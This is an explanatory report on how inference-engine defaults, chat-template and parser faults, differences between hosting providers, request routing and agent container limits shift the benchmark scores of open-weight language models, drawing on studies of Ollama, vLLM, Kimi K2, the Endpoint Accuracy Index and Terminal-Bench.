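| Ollama, penalty off | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 75.97 | 22.22 | 24.24 |
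| Ollama, penalty off | DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 61.87 | 73.54 | 27.27 | 28.79 |
| Ollama, penalty off | Qwen3 4B | 90.75 | 90.75 | 37.88 | 37.88 |
| LMDeploy, extra token removed | DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 73.54 | 78.24 | 35.86 | 35.86 |

Switching off the penalty recovers 11.67 of the 16.60 points that the DeepSeek model lost on GSM8K. Pape and colleagues write that this effectively closes the most extreme gaps, though the model is still 4.93 points short of the reference. They never removed both defaults at once. The gains from removing each default separately add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so the two defaults must damage some of the same answers.

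With the penalty off but the extra token still in place, Ollama scored 73.54%. LMDeploy, which had the extra token but no such penalty, scored the same, and rose to 78.24% once the token was removed. Ollama would probably also score near 78% with both the penalty and the token removed. For Llama 3.1, the separate gains add up to 10.01 points, slightly more than the 9.93-point gap, so the defaults may account for the whole gap there.

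The test itself may also have partly caused the extra token. Ollama normally fills in its own template, which can omit the token because the engine will add it. The researchers supplied a completed template instead, so an ordinary Ollama user may never encounter the duplicate. The penalty, however, applies to anyone who hasn't changed the setting.

The explanation is less complete on GPQA. The DeepSeek model answered 12 fewer questions correctly on Ollama than on the reference. One correction recovered four of them and the other recovered three, but switching off prefix caching, which should only affect rounding, recovered seven. Llama 3.1 without the extra token scored 26.77%, higher than its score on any engine in the main test. With so few questions, it is hard to tell a real correction from luck.

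The defaults also changed the text. With Ollama on GPQA, Llama 3.1 diverged from the reference as early as the 12th token, and the DeepSeek model's answers were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, since Pape and colleagues saw greedy decoding make some reasoning models repeat themselves, and a penalty may cut such loops short. Until the texts diverged, most engines gave the leading token a probability within about 1% of the reference.

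### How far the headline holds

The 16.6-point gap on GSM8K is far too large to be chance. When two engines answer the same questions, only the questions that change between right and wrong matter. If $a$ answers got worse and $b$ improved, the standard error of the net loss is roughly

$$\sqrt{a+b}$$

Here $a+b$ is at most 361, so the standard error is at most 19 questions, and the loss of 219 is more than 11 times that.

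Chance can explain much more on GPQA, which has only 198 questions. The widest gap, 8.59 points, is 17 questions. If 60 questions had changed between right and wrong from one engine to the other, the standard error would be about eight questions, so the gap would be about two standard errors. That would suggest a real difference if the two engines had been chosen in advance, but these are the best and worst of six. If six engines were equally good and their scores varied independently, the gap between best and worst would average about 2.5 standard deviations of a single engine's score.

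The seeds don't settle the matter. Most entries in the main results show a variation of exactly zero across the 12 seeds, which looks very precise. But greedy decoding draws nothing at random, so 12 identical runs contain as much information as one, and the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains. The advice from Pape and colleagues to average over several seeds helps only where runs actually differ. In vLLM they sometimes did, even with greedy decoding. Qwen3 Thinking 30B varied by ±2.56 points between vLLM runs on GPQA, while the gap between all six engines' averages was only 3.45 points. (SimpleQA scores varied on every engine, probably because another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers.)

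In one case, changing the engine reversed the order of two models on GPQA. Qwen3 4B beat the distilled DeepSeek model on five of the six engines, but on LMDeploy DeepSeek led by 35.86% to 35.35%, a difference of one question. Changing how LMDeploy breaks ties between equal logits put Qwen3 4B ahead again, by 34.85% to 32.32%. The LMDeploy scores therefore don't show which model is better at science questions.

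Apart from this case, the five models ranked in the same order on every engine within each benchmark. A leaderboard that runs all its models on one engine may therefore be safer than the headline suggests. Comparing scores from different engines is riskier. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 beat the DeepSeek model on every engine, by between about 6 and 12 points. But someone who compared Llama's score from Ollama (74.30%) with DeepSeek's from transformers (78.47%) would conclude that DeepSeek did better.

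Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test for these two models on an NVIDIA L40 chip, with a batch size of four, and with a temperature of 0.7. The gaps persisted, which the researchers take as evidence that the differences come from software and do not depend on greedy decoding. The table also gives the gaps, in percentage points, without the engines whose defaults caused problems.

| Test | Llama 3.1, all six | Llama 3.1, without Ollama | DeepSeek, all six | DeepSeek, without Ollama and LMDeploy |
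|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, main test | 10.2 | 0.7 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| L40 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 0.9 |
| Batch size of four | 9.9 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 1.6 |

The gap that persists comes mainly from the two defaults. Without them, the engines differ by less than two points in every test. The batching test could hardly have reduced the overall gap, because llama.cpp and Ollama did not support batches in this setup and their scores stayed the same.

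Pape and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, since busy servers use more optimizations than their controlled test did. That is plausible for rounding errors, but the effect of defaults could be smaller in deployment if a careful operator switches the penalty off, or larger if a careless one also adds a wrong template. The results also come from particular releases (Ollama 0.13.5 and vLLM 0.10.2, among others), and later releases can change the defaults.

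### Chat-template and parser faults in Kimi K2

A tool call is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a web search, that gives the tool's name and arguments. Because the model only produces text, the engine also has to write descriptions of the available tools into the prompt, recognise a tool call in the answer and convert it into a form that the harness can execute.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on vLLM 0.11.0. The test, Moonshot AI's K2-Vendor-Verifier, sends 4,000 requests and checks each tool call against its schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts. Moonshot AI's API produced 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones. vLLM produced 218 valid calls, about 17% as many.

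The engineer found three faults:

1. The prompt had no ending. Kimi K2's template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the engine asks for it with a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those options that the template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all instead, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering.
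2. Some prompts contained stray code. In conversations with earlier tool calls, the accompanying text was often empty. vLLM converted each empty text into a list with one empty item. The template expected plain text and printed the programming notation for the list into the prompt.
3. The parser threw away usable calls. Kimi K2 is supposed to label a call in the form "functions.search:2". The parser split this label at the full stop and took the tool's name from the second half. When the model wrote "search:2", there was no second half, so the parser failed and discarded the whole call. Moonshot AI's API avoids much of this trouble by correcting the labels of earlier calls before the model sees them, because the model tends to copy whatever format it finds in the conversation.

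The first fault caused most of the failures. To find it, the engineer filled in the template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a simpler interface, which made most of the failures disappear. The Kimi team then corrected the template for the first two faults, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM for the first and third.

| Result | Moonshot AI's API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
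| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The post's running text gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls after the fixes, which may come from a different run. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold with the same weights.

Valid calls were not always appropriate. The post reports a precision of 81.96% (the share of attempted calls that were appropriate) and a recall of 85.24% (the share of required calls that the model attempted). These figures imply about 1,086 appropriate attempts, 239 unnecessary attempts and 188 missed calls. The post also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, which counts the 3,997 requests that completed. The recorded outcomes of the broken run also add up to 3,997, so this rate was presumably just as high before the fixes and would not have revealed the faults.

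Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the model, which sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot AI's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to block any token that would break a given rule. vLLM had no equivalent when the engineer ran the tests. The official API's perfect record therefore depends on both the model and the Enforcer, and somebody who downloads the weights should not expect to match it by fixing the template alone.

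The engineer recommends checking the sequence of token numbers that reaches the model. This check would expose a missing turn marker, stray code or a doubled beginning-of-sequence token. The check would not reveal a repetition penalty, which acts only after the model computes its logits. An evaluator therefore also needs to set every decoding option explicitly.

### When the server refuses a tool request

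A score of zero can mean that the model never ran. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to small models on four engines. The table shows what each engine did with its default settings. "Structured" means the engine returned a properly formatted tool call, and "text" means it returned ordinary text, which sometimes contained a call.

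| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Refused | Text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Structured | Structured | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama checks a fixed flag in each model's template and rejects the request if the flag does not list tool support. llama.cpp accepted the request with the same weights. vLLM rejected tool requests for every model until the operator switched on tool calls and chose a parser. Even then, neither model produced a structured call. Qwen wrote its call in a format the parser did not recognize, and Phi-3 answered in prose.

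After several failed attempts, the harness then hid the refusals by saving a generic error message as the model's output. Counting tool calls in the transcript would therefore give Phi-3 and Gemma 3 a score of 0%. This flaw is specific to the one harness Tang and Zheng examined, and they note that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, already has separate categories for such errors. They advise evaluators who see a zero to check whether the server refused the request, and then whether it has a suitable parser, before blaming the model.

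Among the models that Ollama accepted, the way tools were described greatly affected how often a model made valid calls. Tang and Zheng measured the share of a model's turns that contained a valid call, averaged over eight episodes of a task. With the standard tool request, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B reached 23%. Adding a plain-text list of tools and an example of the format raised this to 82%, and using the text alone gave 84%. For Llama 3.2, the same three conditions gave 60%, 82% and 44%. Llama 3.2 was trained to produce structured calls, and the text-only prompt did not use that ability.

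These percentages are rough. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B scored 34% with text alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 59%. Pooling all its turns instead of averaging by episode raises the score to 85%, because one episode had 41 turns of mostly repeated valid calls while the other seven ended after one or two turns. The models were also small and heavily quantized, and the vLLM and SGLang tests covered only two of them. The refusals are stronger evidence, since they do not depend on sampling and recurred on two other tasks with the same release of Ollama (0.30.8).

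Constrained decoding removed the formatting errors but left the weaker models unable to stop in full episodes. When Tang and Zheng forced a valid tool call at every step, all nine local models produced one in all eight single-step trials, but in a full episode one of the weaker models reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run. Moonshot AI's Enforcer evidently doesn't force a call at every step, because 2,679 of the 4,000 requests to its API ended without one.

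Tang and Zheng recommend using the same interface for every model when comparing models, and fully describing the configuration when judging a finished system. But in their own results, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B did best with text alone and Llama 3.2 did best with the combination, so any single interface favours some models. An evaluator can accept that bias or give each model its best interface, but then the comparison also depends on the evaluator's skill at finding that interface.

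## One open-weight model served by many providers

People who run an inference engine can inspect its settings, but most users of large open-weight models rent access from a provider and see only the model's name, a price and a few published limits.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and that same month Artificial Analysis compared the companies already hosting it. It ran the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME on each endpoint 32 times at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the median scores from the first comparison and from an update on 20 August.

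| Provider | First results (%) | 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

Parasail's median was one problem below the leaders'. The larger gaps had various causes. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. A Microsoft engineer confirmed the fault, and the company fixed it within days. CompactifAI deliberately compresses the models it sells. It advertised them as 4 to 12 times as fast and 50% to 80% cheaper, with the original accuracy, but its endpoint solved 11 problems where others solved 28. Willison thinks the compression helps explain the low score. If he is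 right, the company chose to trade away some accuracy for speed and lower cost, and its claim about accuracy was wrong.

### Choices and faults

The range of services has grown since then. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 17 endpoints for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Twelve offer a context window of a million tokens, and the other five offer between 262,000 and 524,000. Average prices range from $0.10 to $2.52 per million tokens. Six of the endpoints are labeled with their precision (three FP8 and three 4-bit), and the other eleven are not.

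Whether a 4-bit endpoint has compressed a model depends on the format of the original release. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, gpt-oss-120b natively stores much of its network in 4 bits, so a provider that serves it in that format has not compressed it. Artificial Analysis' reference copy of GLM-5.2 uses FP8, an 8-bit format, so a 4-bit endpoint for that model does discard information.

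Most of the things that providers change can be either a choice or a fault.

| What differs | As a choice | As a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The provider stores weights in fewer bits to save money | The conversion damages the weights |
| Output limit | The provider publishes a cap | Answers stop below the published cap |
| Context window | The provider offers 262,000 tokens instead of a million | The service cuts long prompts without warning |
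| Reasoning effort | The provider sets a lower default | The service ignores the requested level |
| Sampling settings | The provider fixes the temperature | The service accepts a temperature but doesn't apply it |
| Tool calls | The provider leaves out strict checking of arguments | The parser discards usable calls |
| Routing | The router prefers cheap or fast providers | A setting gets lost between router and provider |

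The distinction matters to evaluators because they can plan around a published limit. When Epoch AI tested providers on GPQA-Diamond, it left out those whose limits were too low for the model in question. It could not do that for SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras, which cut some answers off below their advertised limits even though the requests had asked for more. A few other services returned empty or unfinished answers well within the limit. (OpenRouter paid for the tests on its own platform, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.)

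Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a recent model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. This suggests faults more than deliberate cost-cutting, because engineers fix faults over time, while cost-cutting would persist as a model ages.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

A year after the gpt-oss comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares endpoints with its own deployment of the same weights. It runs three tests:

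- BFCL v4-500 has 500 tool-calling tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, including conversations with several calls and cases where the model should not call a tool. Each endpoint takes it three times. Faulty parsers and limits on tools lower the score.
- HLE-250 has 250 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each endpoint takes it ten times. The test is sensitive to output limits, reduced reasoning effort and low precision.
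- AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about sets of documents that run to around 100,000 tokens. Each endpoint takes it ten times. Small context windows and cut prompts lower the score.

For each test, the company divides the endpoint's score $a$ by the reference score $r$, and then averages the three ratios:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{a_{\text{tools}}}{r_{\text{tools}}} + \frac{a_{\text{reasoning}}}{r_{\text{reasoning}}} + \frac{a_{\text{documents}}}{r_{\text{documents}}}\right)$$

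An index of 100% means that the endpoint matches the reference, and the company considers an endpoint at parity when the 95% confidence interval includes 100%. The reference runs on eight NVIDIA B200 chips with the model developer's recommended settings, and the company publishes the commands that launch it. The company tests each endpoint with its highest reasoning mode, largest output limit and largest context window. The index therefore measures what a customer could get by choosing these settings, and a customer who keeps the defaults may get worse results.

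The first results, in August 2026, covered three models. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% in tool calling, while the reference scored 37%. Some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort, much as Azure had done a year earlier. The most restrictive GLM-5.2 endpoints scored half the reference score or less on HLE-250, because they cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. The worst gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 endpoints wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

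These gaps are probably wider than the ones most users would notice. The company weighted its question sets towards hard items and left out tool-calling categories on which models score about the same. That makes faults easier to find, but a loss of 40% on such a set does not mean that 40% of ordinary tool calls fail.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. An endpoint that scored 22% in tool calling and matched the reference on the other two tests would have an index of about 86%. One that lost 30% of the reference score on a single test would still reach 90%, the minimum that Artificial Analysis requires for some of its cost and speed charts. An evaluator who plans to test agents should look at the tool-calling result separately.

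Version 1.1 followed in November 2026, with more models and narrower confidence intervals for the long-document test. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the new results for 15 endpoints. Cost and time in the table are averages per task in the company's general intelligence index, and the last column comes from its separate speed tests.

| Provider | Accuracy (% of reference) | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
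|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104 | $0.35 | 11.2 | 3.4% |
| Nebius | 102 | $0.35 | 5.9 | 7.8% |
| Baseten | 100 | $0.24 | 6.6 | 0.9% |
| CoreWeave | 100 | $0.07 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| Crusoe | 100 | $0.12 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| SambaNova | 99 | $0.49 | 3.0 | 2.2% |
| DeepInfra | 98 | $0.09 | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Scaleway | 98 | $0.39 | 10.3 | 0.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97 | $0.35 | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Parasail | 97 | $0.17 | 7.3 | 0.0% |
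| Novita | 93 | $0.12 | 7.0 | 1.0% |
| Cerebras | 92 | $0.76 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Groq | 90 | $0.32 | 3.7 | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81 | $0.35 | 16.6 | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78 | $0.21 | 6.3 | 0.0% |

Amazon had the lowest score in the August 2025 update and has the highest here. Together AI was in the leading group then and is now second from the bottom. The two comparisons used different tests, so they cannot show how much any endpoint changed, but an old result is a poor guide to a provider's current accuracy. Accuracy is also a poor measure of reliability. DeepInfra came within two points of the reference, although nearly a third of its requests failed in the speed tests. When the company running the comparison has several accuracy runs from the same day, it uses the one with the fewest errors.

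The results for a newer model, GLM-5.3, are more uniform. Of the 28 endpoints in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 22 scored between 95% and 99%, three had no score, and the remaining three scored 77%, 73% and 67%. An index of 67% could mean that an endpoint scored a third below the reference on every test, or that it scored zero on one test and matched the reference on the other two.

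None of the 22 good endpoints reached 100%, though chance should have put some above 100% if they matched the reference. They may all perform slightly worse than the reference. But all the ratios use the same reference scores as denominators, so a slightly lucky reference run would also have lowered every ratio.

A buyer of GLM-5.3 could not have identified the weak endpoints from price or precision. The most expensive endpoint, at $34.52 per task, had the lowest score. The cheapest, at $0.45 per task, came from Multiverse Computing, the company behind CompactifAI, and scored 96%. Two Supernova endpoints labeled FP4 both scored 99%.

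Artificial Analysis sells benchmarking services, so it has a commercial interest in buyers believing that providers differ. It publishes its commands, so others can check the reference. When a provider asks, it repeats a test and displays the latest result. Retesting rewards providers for fixing faults, but they may also tune their services to the three known tests.

The index drops a model once a newer version replaces it, so GLM-5.2 no longer has accuracy scores, though 16 providers still sell it. An evaluator who wants to know how well providers serve an older model has to test them directly.

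### Moonshot AI's vendor verifier

A model's developer can also check how others serve it. Moonshot AI's first verifier, the source of the 4,000 tool-calling requests in the vLLM investigation described earlier, tested only tool calls. The company released a broader verifier with its Kimi K2.6 model, and *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why. Users of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, had complained of strange benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, so it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own API's thinking mode. It then found large differences between its API and other companies' endpoints on another benchmark.

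The new verifier has six parts.

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Preliminary test of settings | Services that do not enforce the required temperature, top-p and similar limits |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | A broken image pipeline, within about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Damage from quantization, or faults in the stored attention values, that builds up over long answers |
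| Tool-call test | Calls at the wrong moment or with badly formed arguments |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | Faults that appear only in a full agent task |

A provider must pass the first check before moving on to the benchmarks. The AIME test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens because problems may not appear in short answers. Moonshot AI has not published its SWE-Bench test, which depends on a separate computing environment.

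The tool-call check has two scores. One is the share of calls whose arguments fit the tool's formal description. The other measures whether the endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot AI's own API:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the tested endpoint does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot AI's API does. The formula gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 84% for the repaired vLLM deployment.

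An endpoint can score an $F_1$ below 100% without being faulty. At a temperature of 1.0, two runs of Moonshot AI's official API would probably not agree perfectly. The score also treats the official API as right on every request, so an endpoint that sensibly declines to call a tool scores lower if the official API called one. The check on arguments avoids this problem because it compares each call with the tool's formal description instead of the official API's response.

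Moonshot AI has an interest in its own service being the standard. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* advertised the official API's advantage in tool calling alongside the test that rivals were supposed to pass. As the vLLM case showed, part of that advantage came from a component outside the published weights. Artificial Analysis doesn't compete with the endpoints it grades, but its staff could misconfigure the reference because they did not build the model.

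Running the whole verifier took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is affordable for a provider but expensive for a customer who wants to check several endpoints every week. In the announcement, Moonshot AI gives scores only for the official API (91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro) and promises a public leaderboard of other vendors. It also offers providers early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

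### Prices, protocols and error messages

Endpoints also differ in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Li and colleagues compared providers using data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among them. For popular models, most providers' listed prices were within 5% of the developer's own, but speed, context windows and error handling varied much more. Six of GLM-5.3's 28 endpoints cost exactly $4.92 per task, but the most expensive of the 28 costs nearly 77 times as much as the least expensive.

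Evaluators can only test providers that offer the API format their harness needs. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that the average model was available from 12.2 of them through an OpenAI-style API, but from only 3.6 through an Anthropic-style API. The few endpoints available to a harness that needs the Anthropic-style API may not be the ones most customers use.

Misreported errors can distort a score. Some providers reported success but returned an empty body, or put an error message inside a response marked as successful. A harness that relies on the status code would record a wrong answer instead of retrying. Other providers labelled their own failures as customer errors. Slow responses can also distort a score if the harness times out. The share of slow responses was below 0.3% at some providers and close to 5% at others, though Li and colleagues do not publish the threshold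 for "slow".

The study also estimated what customers gain from routing requests among providers. Routing cut the cost of about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests by 37.8%, from 7,355 yuan at the official price to 4,577 yuan. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised average speed by about 90%. But the study did not test answer quality, so some of the saving could have come from worse answers. Several of its authors work for the company that runs AI Ping, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.

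### Routers and fixed providers

A router can send two identical requests to different companies. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) measured how much this matters for a common social science task, classifying the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. Eight open-weight models each classified every sentence 100 times at temperature zero through OpenRouter, which sent the requests to 33 providers. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, compared with 100% on the researchers' own hardware.

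The labels are more consistent than the low figure suggests, because a sentence passes only if all 100 of its labels are identical. If every answer had a 1.3% chance of differing from the usual label, independently of the others, only about 27% of sentences would pass. A researcher who classified each sentence once would then get an unusual label on about 1.3% of them. In practice, the unusual labels probably fall mostly on ambiguous sentences.

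Higton and colleagues also divided the variation into two parts. For a label $Y$ and a provider $P$, the standard decomposition is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid P)]}_{\text{within providers}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid P])}_{\text{between providers}}$$

Pinning, or fixing the provider, removes only the variation between providers. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within providers. A single provider may run several kinds of chip or several software versions under one name, and its batches change with demand.

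Variation between providers is still the more dangerous kind for an experiment, because it may not be random. Finn's *Weighted random fallback flattens to uniform under high error rates* explains that gateways commonly send a failed request to another provider. Suppose a router sends 90% of first attempts to provider A and 10% to provider B, and retries a failed request once with the other provider. When neither fails, A answers 90% of requests. If each fails half the time, A's share of the answers drops to about 63%. A researcher who ran a baseline on a quiet day and a new prompt on a busy one could mistake the change of provider for an effect of the prompt, and a larger sample would make the false result look more certain.

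Differences between providers have already damaged published research. Arun Jose's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used models served through OpenRouter. In 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated some of the work and found that both the models' abilities and the legibility of their reasoning depended heavily on the provider, even among endpoints that apparently all used FP8. Jose accepted that bad serving had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence.

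Pinning a model to one provider takes two settings. In Pydantic's software library, one setting lists the preferred providers in order, and the other controls whether requests can go to backup providers when those are unavailable. Listing a single provider is not enough if backups are still allowed. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes another option, which lets a user list backup models. The router tries the next model if the first is down, over its rate limit or blocked by content moderation. An evaluator who left this option on while measuring refusals could score a different model's answers.

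AI safety researchers disagreed in 2026 about how far to trust a pinned provider. Some argued that providers can change precision or software without notice, so researchers should run sensitive experiments on hardware they control. A critic thought this suspicion was exaggerated for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, and considered them very unlikely to degrade or replace a model on purpose. Another participant reported that Claude answered one prompt correctly every time on Amazon Bedrock, but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own API. When the critic repeated the test, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, put stray words into some answers through OpenRouter with Anthropic as the provider, but not through Anthropic's API. The tests were informal, and nobody established the cause. The critic suspected an unintended fault, which would be consistent with the view that these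 companies don't degrade models on purpose, but accepted that the reason for a decline may not matter to a user.

Pinning requests to one provider is therefore a sensible minimum. It keeps the mix of companies from shifting during a study, and its main drawback is that some requests fail when the provider is down. The provider can still update its engine, however. Li and colleagues found that several models became faster in the weeks after providers first listed them, which suggests that such updates are common. An evaluator who compares two prompts or two models can reduce the risk by alternating between them throughout the run, so that an update affects both. Higton and colleagues advise researchers to report all the metadata they can get and to keep the raw responses. With those records, anyone who later learns of a fault at one provider can find the affected responses and rerun those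 requests.

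## How the computing environment and harness affect agent tests

An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The provider's endpoint runs the model, but the commands run on another machine, usually in a container that the evaluator sets up. That machine has its own processor, memory, network connection and time limit. An agent test therefore involves a second stack, which can vary even when the evaluator pins the provider.

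Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as compiling a program or configuring a web server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. A task consists of an instruction, a container with the necessary files, a reference solution, tests that grade the result, and a budget of processor cores, memory and time.

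Small details of the container can determine whether an agent passes a test. Buchanan and colleagues describe repairs that the Chinese developer Z.ai made to Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that its tasks would run properly with the Claude Code harness. In some containers, the agent crashed because a software package was missing. In another task, the agent could see too many processor cores, so it started too many parallel jobs and ran out of memory. Z.ai reported that repairs of this kind raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

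### How slow serving causes timeouts

Most agent tests limit the total time for a task, and waiting for the model uses up part of it. For an agent that takes $K$ steps, the total is roughly

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k + \frac{n_k}{s} + c_k\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the wait before the model starts to answer, $n_k$ the number of tokens it writes, $s$ the endpoint's speed in tokens per second, and $c_k$ the time the command takes to run. Suppose an agent needs 60 steps, each with a one-second wait, 500 tokens and a three-second command. At 100 tokens per second it finishes in 9 minutes. At 25 tokens per second it needs 24 minutes, so the same correct steps would time out under a 15-minute limit. The gpt-oss-120b endpoints that Artificial Analysis compared differed far more than this in average time per task.

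Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 18% with Google's Gemini CLI and 68% with Claude Code, though the two harnesses ran different models. The tests still grade whatever an agent leaves behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed.

Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. With the normal limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The longer limit closed most of this gap and reduced the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5, so most of Codex's advantage came from its speed.

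That experiment changed the time limit, not the speed of the endpoints, so it shows that scores are sensitive to speed but does not directly measure the effect of slow serving. The direct evidence is weaker. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API was slower at busy times, but the company had not formally measured the effect. Anthropic suggests running public tests at several times and on several days.

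Changing the time limit can also make scores incomparable. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, but the limit for most tasks was five minutes. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run. The agent still came first with the correct limits.

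### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic began its experiment because its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors. Software that runs containers has separate settings for the resources it reserves for a container and the hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a different service, which tolerated brief spikes.

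Anthropic tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table divides the results at three times the recommended amounts (3x). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if resources had no effect.

| Change in limits | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
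|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| 1x to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources up to 3x mainly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed because, according to Anthropic, most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway.

Above 3x, the extra resources helped agents solve more tasks. Errors fell by 1.6 points, which would explain fewer than half of the additional successes even if every prevented crash had become a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. For example, in one task the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents start by installing several large data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write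 any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors agents that use memory efficiently, and they lose that advantage when the limit is generous.

The boundary at 3x is less certain than the six-point gap, because the success rate may have risen between 1x and 3x despite the p-value of 0.40. The overall figures allow for a rise of about two points. With that p-value, such a rise implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a true gain of five points would also be compatible with the data. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

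The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from the software-repair test SWE-bench, with ten attempts per problem, five times the memory raised Anthropic's scores by only 1.54 points. These tasks need less memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of roughly 5% to 10% on Terminal-Bench 2 with both the memory and the time limits removed. This agrees with the direction of Anthropic's result, but it cannot separate the effect of memory from that of time.

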